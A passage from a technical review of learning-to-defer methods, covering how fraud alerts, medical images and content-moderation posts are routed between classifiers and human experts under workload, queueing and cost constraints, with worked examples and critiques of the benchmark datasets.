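For a single application, the option with the highest weighted probability of being right also has the lowest expected cost. For a batch, the assignment with the highest total weighted probability does not always have the lowest expected cost, because the solver adds up weighted probabilities from cases with very different stakes. Raising the weighted probability by 0.10 lowers the expected cost by 0.053 if the application is 50% likely to be fraudulent, but by only 0.008 if it is 2% likely. The solver counts the two gains equally, so it may assign a good analyst to the second case instead of the first. Multiplying each weighted probability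 by the average cost weight of its case would correct this.

### Fraud review with nine simulated analysts

The paper tests DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. The applications are synthetic but modelled on real ones. The alert model wrongly flagged either 5% or 15% of the honest applications. Combined with three values of $w$, these two rates give six scenarios, each with its own team of nine simulated analysts. An analyst's chance of error depended on the alert model's score and on the details of the application, including the applicant's age. The training data had about 2,900 decisions per analyst, from alerts assigned at random, so the selection problem described in the previous section doesn't arise.

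Of the four baselines, one rejects every flagged application, one lets the classifier decide everything, and one distributes the alerts at random. The fourth uses the one-vs-all loss of Verma and colleagues, with a separate model for each analyst. It goes through the alerts in turn and assigns each to the best analyst with capacity left. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Reject all | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
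|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF has the lowest cost in every row. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the baseline, which is probably one-vs-all, since the rounded figures in the table give about 8.8% for it. The advantage over one-vs-all was statistically significant in five of the six scenarios. In the first row, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. With the cost of false alarms this low, both DeCCaF's expertise model and the one-vs-all models ranked the analysts' correct and incorrect decisions worse than chance.

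DeCCaF differs from the one-vs-all baseline in both its shared expertise model and its joint assignment. The paper attributes DeCCaF's better results to the shared model, but the test can't separate the effects of the two. The test also provides little evidence about when to defer, because the classifier and each of the nine analysts had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts.

### A confidence gate with random assignment

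An earlier benchmark from the same group includes a baseline that sends cases to people based on the model's confidence alone, which none of those baselines does. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulates 50 fraud analysts with daily limits and, in some settings, with half the team absent. In all three of its policies, a fraud model ranks the applications in a batch. The system rejects the top 5%, sends the next ones to analysts until they reach capacity, and accepts the rest.

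The policies differ only in which analyst gets which case. One assigns cases at random. A greedy policy takes cases one at a time and assigns each to the available analyst with the lowest predicted cost. A joint policy minimises the predicted cost over the whole batch. The table shows the total cost for each pool, averaged over the settings tested. The fraud model alone had a cost of 918.

| Pool of analysts | Random | Greedy | Joint |
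|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 755 | 780 | 778 |
| Standard | 738 | 771 | 780 |
| Strongly influenced by the model's score | 815 | 888 | 796 |
| Reliant on few features | 759 | 758 | 742 |
| Biased against older applicants | 724 | 717 | 699 |

The crudest policy performed best with the mixed and standard pools. Alves and colleagues suggest this was because the training data contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well. Joint assignment performed best with the other three pools, whose analysts follow simpler patterns that a model can learn more easily.

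The greedy and joint policies use the same estimates, so the gap between them mostly reflects the effect of joint assignment. The gain is large in one pool, modest in two and close to zero in the mixed pool. In the standard pool, joint assignment did slightly worse than greedy. When the estimates are noisy, many of the advantages a solver finds are due to chance, so better optimisation can't make up for poor estimates of the analysts' performance.

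Assigning cases by skill can also make staff evaluations unfair. The DeCCaF paper points out that a very good analyst may receive all the hardest cases, which would make her record look worse than a weaker colleague's. It suggests occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply clean data for retraining.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

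A bank can collect a day's alerts before assigning them, but a service that must respond at once can't wait for a batch. Wu and colleagues keep a running count $Q_j$ of how far expert $j$ is above her target share $s_j$. After each case, the count changes to

$$\max\big(Q_j+\mathbf{1}[\text{expert } j \text{ got the case}]-s_j,\ 0\big),$$

and the next case goes to the expert with the highest value of $\hat\alpha_j(x)-\eta Q_j$. The term $\eta Q_j$ is an estimate of the shadow price that moves with the workload. In the experiments $\eta$ is 0.5. An expert with a 25% share who has just taken her first case has a count of 0.75, so her estimated accuracy drops by 0.375 for the next case. The penalty disappears after three cases have gone to others.

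A smaller $\eta$ would affect the choice of expert less but let workloads stray further from their targets. The regret bound reflects this trade-off by including $\eta$ for every case. At $\eta=0.5$ that is half an error per case, which makes the bound too loose to be useful, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

Most of those experiments used two options, which in one test were a human annotator and a neural network classifying noisy photographs. Learned assignment always made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares of cases. On tissue images, with the work split evenly between two classifiers, the error rate was about 23%. The rate was 16% for an optimistic benchmark that had no workload limits and used accuracies learned from the test data.

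The fixed shares also helped the system learn, because every expert kept getting cases and the system could keep collecting evidence about all of them. A policy with no deliberate exploration did about as well as one that explored. But the method assumes that the true label arrives right after each answer. Its shares are also long-run averages, so an expert could still get too many cases in one afternoon.

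Assigning 100 cases at a time gave a small further improvement on a bank marketing dataset. Medium-sized batches had the fewest errors, because very small ones made it harder to hold the shares steady and very large ones delayed learning. People whose cases are in a batch have to wait for it to fill.

### How a queue changes the value of deferring

Delay has a cost of its own when deferred cases wait for an expert. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a language model's wrong answer costs $c_e$, a consultation costs $c_{\text{exp}}$, and each waiting case costs $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round. Deferring a case adds to the wait of later ones, so its full cost $M(b)$ depends on the number $b$ already waiting. The best policy defers if the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

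$$1-\frac{M(b)}{c_e}.$$

The cost $M(b)$ is easy to compute for the last query of a run, when no later cases can be held up. Suppose one expert finishes a case with probability $\mu$ in each round. Then

$$M(b)=c_{\text{exp}}+c_{\text{hold}}\,\frac{b+1-\mu}{\mu}.$$

With the paper's experimental values ($c_e=1$, $c_{\text{exp}}=0.25$, $c_{\text{hold}}=0.03$ and $\mu=0.35$), the thresholds are as follows.

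| Cases already waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the system should defer the case to the expert when no other cases are waiting. It should keep the model's answer when four cases are waiting, even though the expert is no less accurate then. At eight cases the queue is full and the system can't defer at all.

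Saketos and colleagues tested their policy on medical exam questions against a version that ignored the queue. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared every deferred question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for low regret when experts were slower. The simulation had a single pool of interchangeable experts, so it doesn't cover the choice between a long wait for a specialist and a short wait for a generalist, which a service with several queues would also have to make.

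Content moderation has the same problem on a larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise platforms' use of fixed thresholds because the number of posts and the capacity for review change over time. Their model selects posts for human review and sets the order in which people see them. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), platforms typically assign posts to reviewers at random, for fairness and equal workloads. Random assignment gives up any gain from matching posts to reviewers, so platforms can optimise only the order of review.

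### Radiology worklists

Radiologists often choose their next scan from a shared list, so a hospital can't simply assign cases to them, but it can control which scans each of them sees. In *LBA*, Rosemarin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied this with three years of data from an Israeli medical institution with more than 40 readers. They compared three policies in a simulation with 10 readers and 60 scans.

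The first policy shows every scan to every reader. The second, a common rule, shows a scan only to the relevant subspecialists for the first third of the time before its deadline, then to a wider group, and finally to all readers. The third is a neural network trained on simulated schedules that shows each reader at most 10 scans. The penalty for a scan grows exponentially with its lateness, so one scan that is two hours late counts for more than seven that are one hour late.

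The learned policy had the lowest average penalty, at 69. Showing everything to everyone gave 75.5, and the widening rule gave 82. The widening rule got the most scans read on time (74%) but left more of them very late. No scan was more than an hour late under the learned policy. Shorter lists reduced the penalty further, to 59 with two scans per reader, but gave readers less freedom to choose.

Rosemarin and colleagues assume that a radiologist outside her subspecialty reads scans more slowly but just as accurately. Their study is therefore evidence that controlling access can reduce delays, but it does not show whether matching scans to readers would reduce diagnostic errors.

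### When no suitable expert is free

If the right specialist is away, the service can use the classifier's answer, ask someone less suitable, or hold the case. These options fit into the same comparison as before once waiting has a price. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of some kind of lesion, a generalist who is free now on 76%, and a specialist who is back tomorrow on 92%. With a fee of 0.02 for either person, the values are 0.70 now, 0.74 now, and 0.90 minus the cost of a day's delay. Holding the case is best if that cost is below 0.16. The cost has to include the slot that the case will take from someone else tomorrow. (Asking two people about one case uses up two slots.)

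A one-day delay may matter little for a slowly changing mole but a great deal for a violent threat that thousands of people are reading. A solver such as DeCCaF's could include "hold" as an option with its own penalty, so that it doesn't have to assign a case to an unsuitable person to fill a quota.

If the case can't wait, somebody has to choose a default label, and the most likely label is often a bad choice. Suppose the classifier gives a lesion a 10% chance of being melanoma, and a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment. Calling the lesion benign has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2, while calling the patient in has an expected loss of 0.90. The classifier also has to be usable on the cases it normally hands over, which is the reason the DeCCaF paper gives for training it separately.

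A router cannot fix a shortage of experts that lasts for weeks. *From model failure to system harm*, on the safety of AI in healthcare, warns that a threshold that finds more disease can still make care worse if the extra referrals exceed what specialists can handle. It recommends deciding before launch how to respond when capacity runs out or delays become serious, for example by changing the threshold, adding staff, using the system for fewer kinds of case, or withdrawing it.

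## Consulting several experts on one case

The policies described so far mostly use one party's answer for each case, but hospitals often want more than one. In double reading, two radiologists read the same scan separately so that the second can catch the first one's mistakes, and a third may settle a disagreement. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, give the example of tumour boards, where radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and surgeons review a cancer patient's case together. A router that picks one member of the board would lose what the others know.

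### When a vote helps

Suppose three dermatologists each decide whether a lesion is malignant, and each is right 80% of the time. The service goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896.$$

Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time, and the policy takes their majority vote. If their errors are independent, the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they share all their errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one expert. When a correct answer is worth 1 and each opinion carries a fee of 0.02, the vote is worth 0.836 with independent errors and 0.74 with shared errors, compared with 0.78 for asking one expert.

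A majority vote can even be less accurate than each of its members. If exactly two of three experts are wrong on 30% of lesions and none is wrong on the rest, each expert can still be 80% accurate, but the vote is right only 70% of the time.

Experts can make the same errors without talking to each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each dermatologist is right on 95% of easy lesions and 35% of hard ones, and a quarter of lesions are hard. Each is again 80% accurate overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the vote is right on 99.3% of easy lesions and 28.2% of hard ones, which averages 81.5%. Voting loses most of its benefit overall, and on hard lesions it is less accurate than a single dermatologist.

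Weak members can also make a vote less accurate than its best member. Suppose one dermatologist is 90% accurate and the other two are each 60% accurate. If their errors are independent, an equal-weight majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the service should follow the best dermatologist alone.

Double reading, with a third reader only when the first two disagree, is as accurate as a majority vote of three and takes less work. If readers make independent errors and each is 80% accurate, the first two disagree on 32% of cases, so a case takes 2.32 readings on average instead of 3. The group methods below don't reduce the work this way because they all choose the group's members before anyone answers.

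A service can't work out how much a vote would help from each expert's accuracy alone. It also needs to count how often experts are wrong on the same case, which requires cases that several of them answered, so an archive with one opinion per case isn't enough.

### Committees with learned weights

Keswani and colleagues train a router that gives the classifier a weight $w_0(x)$ and each expert a weight $w_j(x)$, all between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to add up to one. Each label's total is

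$$v_k(x)=w_0(x)\,p_k(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m_j=k],$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $k$. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities, and the system returns the label with the highest one.

Suppose the classifier has weight 0.4 and gives a lesion a 25% chance of being a melanoma and a 75% chance of being a mole. The pigmented-lesion specialist has weight 0.8 and says melanoma, and the generalist has weight 0.5 and says mole. Melanoma scores 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 and mole scores 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. The system answers "melanoma" but gives it a probability of only 0.52. The mixture method of Hemmer and colleagues has a similar training objective, but once deployed it picks one party instead of using all the answers as this system does.

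The training loss is the log loss of the combined prediction plus the classifier's own log loss. An untrained classifier almost always predicts poorly, so the router could learn to exclude it from the committee before it improves. Keswani and colleagues therefore start with the classifier's loss alone and gradually add the loss of the combined prediction.

The full committee has to consult every expert on every case, since each can get some weight. To reduce the number of consultations, another version draws a few committee members at random, in proportion to their weights. In a small simulation with two experts, each reliable on a different third of the cases, the full committee made no errors. Drawing a single member gave 91% accuracy, because the draw sometimes picked the wrong one.

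### Accuracy for different groups of people

A committee can be more accurate overall and still treat some people worse, for example if the router gives most weight to experts who do badly on one group's cases. Keswani and colleagues tried two changes to the loss. A balanced version weights groups equally, regardless of their size, and a minimax version minimises the loss of whichever group has the higher loss. Neither version requires information about a person's group once the system is in use.

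They tested both on about 25,000 Twitter posts, which the system had to label as offensive or not. A dialect language model had classified 36% of the posts as African-American English. Of 20 simulated moderators, 15 were less accurate on those posts, and the other five were less accurate on the rest. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Method | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
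|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89 | 96 | 86 |
| Random committee of five | 84 | 85 | 83 |
| Fixed committee of the most accurate | 96 | 95 | 97 |
| Learned committee | 92 | 97 | 89 |
| Learned committee, balanced | 94 | 98 | 92 |
| Learned committee, minimax | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Learned committee, minimax, five members | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The minimax version cut the gap between the dialects from ten points to one. But the fixed committee, which needs no router, came within two points of the minimax version, and the standard error of the committee's accuracy was three points. The committee's main drawback is that the same few people have to read every post. The simulated moderators also made their errors independently, which is close to the best case for any kind of voting.

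Keswani and colleagues got a less impressive result with real people. They paid 170 crowd workers to label 1,471 posts, and about ten workers labeled each post. The workers were 77% accurate on average, but individuals ranged from 38% to 98%. On posts in African-American English, 75 workers were more accurate than on the other posts, by an average of 7.1 points, while 92 were more accurate on the other posts, by an average of 8.5 points.

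The learned committee was 85% accurate, compared with 78% for the classifier alone. Accuracy rose from 80% to 83% on African-American English posts and from 76% to 87% on the other posts, so the gap between the two groups stayed at four points but now favored the other posts. The gaps were no smaller with the balanced and minimax versions, at six and four points. Keswani and colleagues conclude that their method increased fairness as well as accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless fairness means only that neither group lost accuracy.

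A plain majority vote of everyone who had labelled a post was about 87% accurate, so the learned weights didn't add anything there. If ten people are each right 77% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote should be right about 97% of the time. Some of the ten-point shortfall may come from mistakes in the reference labels, but much of it probably comes from posts that most people misjudge.

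Small committees did badly on this dataset. The version that picks members at random needed about 60 members to match the classifier. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the workers' short records, since each worker had labelled only 50 to 100 posts.

### Conformal sets of experts

Verma and colleagues let the size of the group depend on the case. They have in mind services where an extra opinion costs almost nothing, for example because the system can message several people at once. Their method adapts conformal prediction, which the hybrid of Bary and colleagues uses for sets of plausible labels, to build sets of experts. If $j^*$ is the expert most likely to be right on a case and $C(x)$ is the set, the aim is

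$$\Pr\big(j^*\notin C(x)\big)\le \varepsilon.$$

To compute the naive score, the system uses calibration cases that all the experts have answered. For each case, it ranks the experts by estimated accuracy and adds up their estimates from the top until it has included every expert who was right. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first and third experts were right, the score is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0. The system then sets the cutoff from these scores in the same way as for sets of labels. For a new case, it adds experts in the same order until the sum of their estimates reaches the cutoff.

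Lucky guesses are a problem because they raise the score. If the fourth expert also happens to be right, the score rises to 2.2, although nobody would have chosen to consult her. Enough such cases push the cutoff so high that the sets include nearly every expert.

The regularised version instead includes expert $j$ if

$$s_j(x)+\beta\,(s_j(x)-\kappa)>1-\lambda,$$

where $s_j(x)$ is her estimated accuracy. The term with $\beta$ raises the scores of experts above $\kappa$ and lowers the rest. Verma and colleagues choose $\kappa$ so that estimates below it are rare, $\beta$ to keep the sets small, and $\lambda$ to limit how often the sets miss experts who were right. Rearranging the inequality gives a single cutoff on the estimate, $s_j>(1-\lambda+\beta\kappa)/(1+\beta)$. With $\kappa=0.5$, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the cutoff is 0.6, and the set contains the first two experts. Each expert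 now gets in on her own estimate, whatever the others' estimates add up to.

The guarantee covers which experts are in the set, not whether the answer is correct. Like the guarantee for sets of labels, it holds only on average over all cases. The best expert on a difficult lesion may be right only 55% of the time, and even when she is right, the others in the set can outvote her.

The aim is to include the expert most likely to be right on a case, but calibration data show only who was right. If the best expert happened to be wrong, a set that includes everyone who was right can still leave her out. The two goals coincide when the best expert is always right, as in the paper's simulation.

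That simulation used CIFAR-10 images and ten experts, each always right on some classes and either always wrong or guessing on the others. The ideal set contained exactly the experts who were reliable on the image's class. The naive sets were too large, especially when unreliable experts guessed and were sometimes right. The regularised sets were close to the ideal size with both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss.

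Verma and colleagues then took a majority vote within each adaptive set and compared it with a vote of the five top-ranked experts. When only one or two experts were reliable, system accuracy was about 90% with the adaptive sets, compared with less than 80% with the fixed five. The methods were equally accurate with three or more reliable experts, because three reliable experts are a majority of five.

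The comparison omits an obvious alternative, which is to ask only the top-ranked expert. A vote can't improve on an expert who is always right, so ordinary deferral might have done just as well here. The test shows that adaptive sets avoid the harm that a committee of the wrong size can do. Showing that they are better than a single good choice would require experts who all make some mistakes, and different mistakes from one another.

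### One ranking for any group size

The top-k method that Montreuil and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 sends each case to the $k$ best options, which can include the classifier. The loss on a case is the sum of the errors and fees of all the chosen options, counted as before.

Because the loss is a sum, the best group of size $k$ is the $k$ options with the lowest expected costs. For the dark, uneven lesion in the first section, these costs are 0.28 for the generalist, 0.30 for the pigmented-lesion specialist, 0.42 for the third dermatologist and 0.45 for the classifier. The best group of two is the generalist and the specialist, and the best group of three adds the third dermatologist.

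Like the two-stage losses described earlier, the surrogate loss weights each option by the total cost of the alternatives. It doesn't depend on $k$, so the service trains one ranking and can change the group size afterwards, for example when it is short of staff. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent for every $k$, so it leads to the best group for each size. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) develops the version that trains the classifier and the router together.

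"Best" here refers to the sum of the members' individual costs, which ignores how well they do as a team. Suppose three dermatologists are each 80% accurate and share all their errors, while three others are each 78% accurate and make independent errors. The top-3 rule picks the first three, whose majority vote is right 80% of the time, although the other three's would be right 88% of the time. The sum also grows with every extra member, so minimizing it alone never favors asking more than one person.

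### Choosing the group size for each case

The adaptive version adds a second model that chooses $k$ for each case. Its loss is the error of the group's combined answer plus a penalty on the total fees. The service decides how to combine the answers, such as by majority vote. Shared errors do matter here, because a fourth opinion that never changes the outcome only adds to the fees. But the model can choose only how far down the ranking to go, so it can't skip the second-ranked expert in favour of someone whose errors are different.

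On CIFAR-10, Montreuil and colleagues simulated six experts who were each 94% accurate on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. With majority voting, the adaptive version reached 95.53% accuracy at an average fee of 0.192 per image, compared with 94.7% at 0.199 for the best fixed group size. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the fee fell by only about 4%, so the system still consulted nearly as many experts.

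The difference was larger in a test on Californian house prices, with a main model and five experts trained on different regions. When the system averaged the group's predictions, the adaptive version had a root-mean-square error (multiplied by 100) of 8.53 at an average fee of 0.095, compared with 10.08 for a fixed group size. Adding experts from more distant regions made the average less accurate, so stopping early reduced the error.

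Some of the paper's other results count only the answer in the group that was closest to the truth, which lowers the reported error. On that measure, the adaptive version needed an average of 4.77 answers to reach an error of 6.23, while a fixed group needed all six to reach 6.21. A real service couldn't achieve either error because it doesn't know which answer is closest.

In another of the paper's tests, voting helped only modestly. Six networks trained on small, overlapping parts of SVHN were between 56% and 67% accurate, and the best adaptive vote reached 71.6%. Consulting too many of the networks lowered accuracy. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong digits, a vote of all six would have been right about 93% of the time.

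### Combining an expert's answer with the classifier's

In the top-k method the classifier can vote like any other member of the group. A vote throws away its probabilities, though, and it ignores which mistakes each expert tends to make. Bayes' rule can use both. If expert $j$ gives the answer $m$, the updated probability of label $k$ is proportional to

$$p_k(x)\,\Pr(m_j=m\mid y=k).$$

The second factor comes from her confusion matrix. The pigmented-lesion specialist from the earlier example answered "mole" for 10% of melanomas, 85% of moles and 30% of keratoses. The classifier gives a lesion probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for these three diagnoses. If she says "mole", multiplying each probability by her matching rate gives 0.055, 0.255 and 0.045. Dividing these by their total gives a 72% chance of a mole and a 15% chance of a melanoma, so the system follows her, even though the classifier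 had favoured melanoma.

Now suppose the classifier gives 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02, and she says "melanoma". The same calculation gives a 66% chance of a mole and a 30% chance of a melanoma. The combined answer is therefore "mole", despite her diagnosis, although a clinic that is very worried about missing a melanoma would still call the patient in.

This formula assumes that, for a given diagnosis, her mistakes are independent of the classifier's. If both tend to misread blurred photographs in the same way, the formula counts the same evidence twice and gives an overconfident estimate. Showing her the classifier's answer before she gives her own would cause the same problem.

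### Correcting an expert's answer

An expert can be useful even when her answers are usually wrong. If she always called melanomas moles and moles melanomas, an ordinary router would never send her these cases because her accuracy on them would be zero, but the service could recover every diagnosis by swapping her answers.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* applies this idea to numerical predictions. If the model predicts $h$ and expert $j$ answers $M_j$, the system returns

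$$\hat Y=M_j+\Delta_j(M_j-h),$$

where $\Delta_j$ is a correction learned from her past answers. A constant $\Delta_j$ removes a steady bias. A correction of $-0.3\,(M_j-h)$ gives a weighted average, with 70% from the expert and 30% from the model. The experiments use cubic functions, which can also treat large disagreements differently from small ones.

Correcting a forecaster's bias can change whom the system should ask. Suppose the model's average squared error is 9. A forecaster's predictions are on average 3 degrees too high, with a random error of variance 1, and her fee is 2. Without correction, her expected squared error is $3^2+1=10$, so the total loss from asking her is 12 and the router should keep the model's prediction. With the bias removed, the total loss falls to $1+2=3$, so the router should ask her.

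The system has to learn how to correct each expert while also learning how useful it is to ask her. Early on, a good expert looks bad because the correction is still poor. The paper's method therefore judges each expert by an optimistic estimate of her error after correction, so it doesn't stop consulting her too soon. For a new expert, it can start from a correction learned from all the experts. Its regret over $T$ cases grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, provided the outcome becomes known every time and simple linear models describe the best corrections and the errors.

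The paper compares this method with seven others that use experts' answers unchanged. The table shows the average squared error plus fees.

| Data | With correction | Best method without correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne temperatures | 4.49 | 4.61 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.73 | 4.02 | 7.3% |
| Delhi weather | 2.59 | 2.64 | 1.7% |

A simpler router matched the new one on three of the four datasets when it used the same corrections. So most of the gain seems to come from the corrections, and less from how the new router chooses whom to ask. As fees rose fiftyfold on the Jena data, the system went from consulting experts in 96% of cases to 0.1%, and its advantage nearly disappeared.

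All the experts were models or simulated sensors. People's estimates may be harder to correct because their biases can shift. For example, a radiologist who learns that the system always lowers her estimates may start giving higher ones.

### Choosing what the expert gets to see

A service can also improve an answer by giving the expert more information, such as the patient's history or another test. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the expert and the extra information together, before obtaining that information. The best pair minimizes the sum of the expected error and the fees for the expert and the information.

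Choosing the person first can go wrong. In this invented example, the fees are 0.03 for the history, 0.02 for the generalist and 0.15 for the specialist. Each cell shows accuracy, then accuracy minus fees.

| Expert | Photograph only | Photograph and history |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.72 |
| Specialist | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.77 |

With only the photograph, the generalist is the better choice, and adding the history doesn't change her value after fees. But the history makes the specialist much more useful, so the service should pay for the history and the specialist.

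One natural way to train such a system is to multiply a smooth loss for the choice of expert by a smooth loss for the choice of information. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this method is inconsistent. Suppose the first expert has a cost of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with an expensive extra test, while the second has a cost of 0.20 with or without it. The best option is the first expert without the test. With exponential losses, however, the router compares twice the square root of the product of each expert's two costs, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It picks the second expert because the first expert's score includes the high cost of the test, even though the best option doesn't use it.

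Their own method picks one expert without extra information as a reference. For every other pair, it estimates the chance of an error separately for cases where the reference is right and where it is wrong. If a pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. This helps in training because every record shows whether the reference was right, while the service may be able to obtain the extra information for only some records. In a simulation where one record in four had the extra information, the method reduced the variance of the estimates by 47.5%.

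The gains in the main tests were small. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the experts were three language models and the extra information was retrieved text. The average cost was 0.576 with the new method and 0.584 when the system treated every pair as a separate class. On fraud detection, the costs were 0.253 and 0.258, respectively. Montreuil and colleagues measured these costs on the same development data they used to choose settings, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for both methods.

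The experts in both tests were models, and the training procedure relies on that. Once the service has obtained a piece of information, it can show every model the case with and without it and compare the answers. A dermatologist who has read a patient's history can't then judge the photograph as if she hadn't, so a clinic would have to collect the answers in a fixed order or from different people.

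## What tests with simulated and real experts show

The accuracy figures for multi-expert policies come almost entirely from answers that researchers generated with a program or that people gave before any router existed. Neither kind of answer shows how an expert, such as a dermatologist, behaves when a system picks her for a case.

### How researchers simulate experts

The most common way to simulate an expert needs only a labelled dataset. The researcher chooses some classes on which the expert is always right, and the expert gives a random label on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag built CIFAR-10 experts this way, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* attributes the practice to a lack of large public datasets with answers from several people.

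These specialties are much easier to learn than real ones. Someone who guesses among ten classes gets three images of the same class right about once in a thousand tries, so three correct answers nearly prove that an expert knows the class. By the earlier estimate, it takes about 150 answers from each of two dermatologists to tell 80% accuracy from 70%. A simulated expert's skill also changes only from one class to another, and the network is already learning to recognise those classes. A real dermatologist's skill can vary among cases with the same diagnosis, and the labels don't record those differences.

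Liu and colleagues use a milder contrast between experts. In one of their CIFAR-100 tests, each expert is right 94% of the time on two classes of living things, 75% on the other 48, and at chance on the remaining 50 classes. By these figures, an expert is right on about 38% of all images and is 19 percentage points more accurate than a colleague on only two of the 100 classes. That is closer to a team in which everyone is competent and each person has a small edge. But skill still depends only on the label, so an expert is as likely to misjudge a clear photograph of a trout as a murky one.

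### Errors that depend on the case

The fraud analysts in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* make errors that depend on the application in front of them. Let $z$ be a weighted sum of the application's details and the alert model's score, scaled so that the size of the weights doesn't matter. Each analyst has her own weights, and her error rates are

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}\mid x)=\sigma(\beta_0-s z),\qquad \Pr(\text{missed fraud}\mid x)=\sigma(\beta_1+s z),$$

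where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set her basic error rates, and $s$ sets how strongly the details affect her.

An analyst with $\beta_0=\beta_1=-1$ and $s=2$ has a 27% rate of both false alarms and missed frauds when $z$ is 0. When $z$ is 0.5, she leans towards accepting the application, so her false alarm rate falls to 12% and she misses 50% of frauds. When $z$ is −0.5, the two rates swap. A router has to use the applications' details to predict which ones she will be too lenient with, because the true label alone isn't enough.

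These analysts are still simpler than people, because their habits follow one short formula and never change during the day. The researchers also set each analyst's error rates so that her decisions cost less, on average, than rejecting every flagged application. Part of the savings over that baseline therefore comes from how the researchers set the error rates.

### Datasets with real people's answers

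CIFAR-10H has by far the largest crowd. According to Bary and colleagues, 2,571 people each labelled 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gives each image between 47 and 63 answers. The true labels come from the original dataset, not from the crowd. People were right on 94.87% of their images on average, with a standard deviation of 5.28 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points over 200 images, so most of the spread reflects real differences between people.

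The dataset provides far less information about specialties. The average person made about ten mistakes, spread over ten classes, which is too few to show which classes that person finds hard. If the images were assigned at random, two people chosen at random have only about four images in common, so their errors on the same cases are hard to compare. Montreuil and colleagues report tests with 5 to 20 real annotators from this crowd. But each person labelled only 2% of the images, so an expert with an answer for every image can't be one person.

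MiceBone comes closer to a real team. It contains 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone, which annotators sorted by whether the collagen fibres run in similar directions, run in different directions, or are not of interest. Liu and colleagues report that 79 professional annotators took part and that eight of them, who serve as the experts, labelled the whole dataset. They also write that each image has labels from at most five annotators, which contradicts this. One of the eight was right on 87% of the training images and 86% of the test images. Nguyen and colleagues found, however, that the annotator with the best training record did less well on the test images.

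Liu and colleagues don't explain who set the true labels for MiceBone. They also test pools of different sizes by adding the eight annotators in a fixed order, so a change in performance could come from the pool's size or from who joined it.

Chaoyang is the main pathology dataset in this literature. Three pathologists classified images of colon tissue from a hospital in China as normal, serrated, adenocarcinoma or adenoma, with accuracies of 87%, 91% and 99%. Liu and colleagues use the first two pathologists as experts and leave out the third because that pathologist is nearly perfect. For larger pools, they add simulated experts with the same settings as the real ones, so their team of eight contains two pathologists and six simulated experts.

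With only the two real pathologists in the pool, every system that Liu and colleagues trained was wrong on less than 2% of the test images, while the pathologists' own error rates are 13% and 9%. Either the routers avoided nearly all of the pathologists' mistakes, or the test images are easier than the images used to measure those error rates.

Real, identifiable people also supplied the chest X-ray readings used by Hemmer and colleagues and the judgements of offensive posts collected by Keswani and colleagues.

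Bary and colleagues point out that HAM10000 contains no human annotations that could serve as experts' answers, so their study and the one by Verma and colleagues both used synthetic experts. Their results on HAM10000 therefore provide no evidence about how dermatologists differ, even though the dataset seems like the natural test for a service with dermatologists.

### When readers help to set the true label

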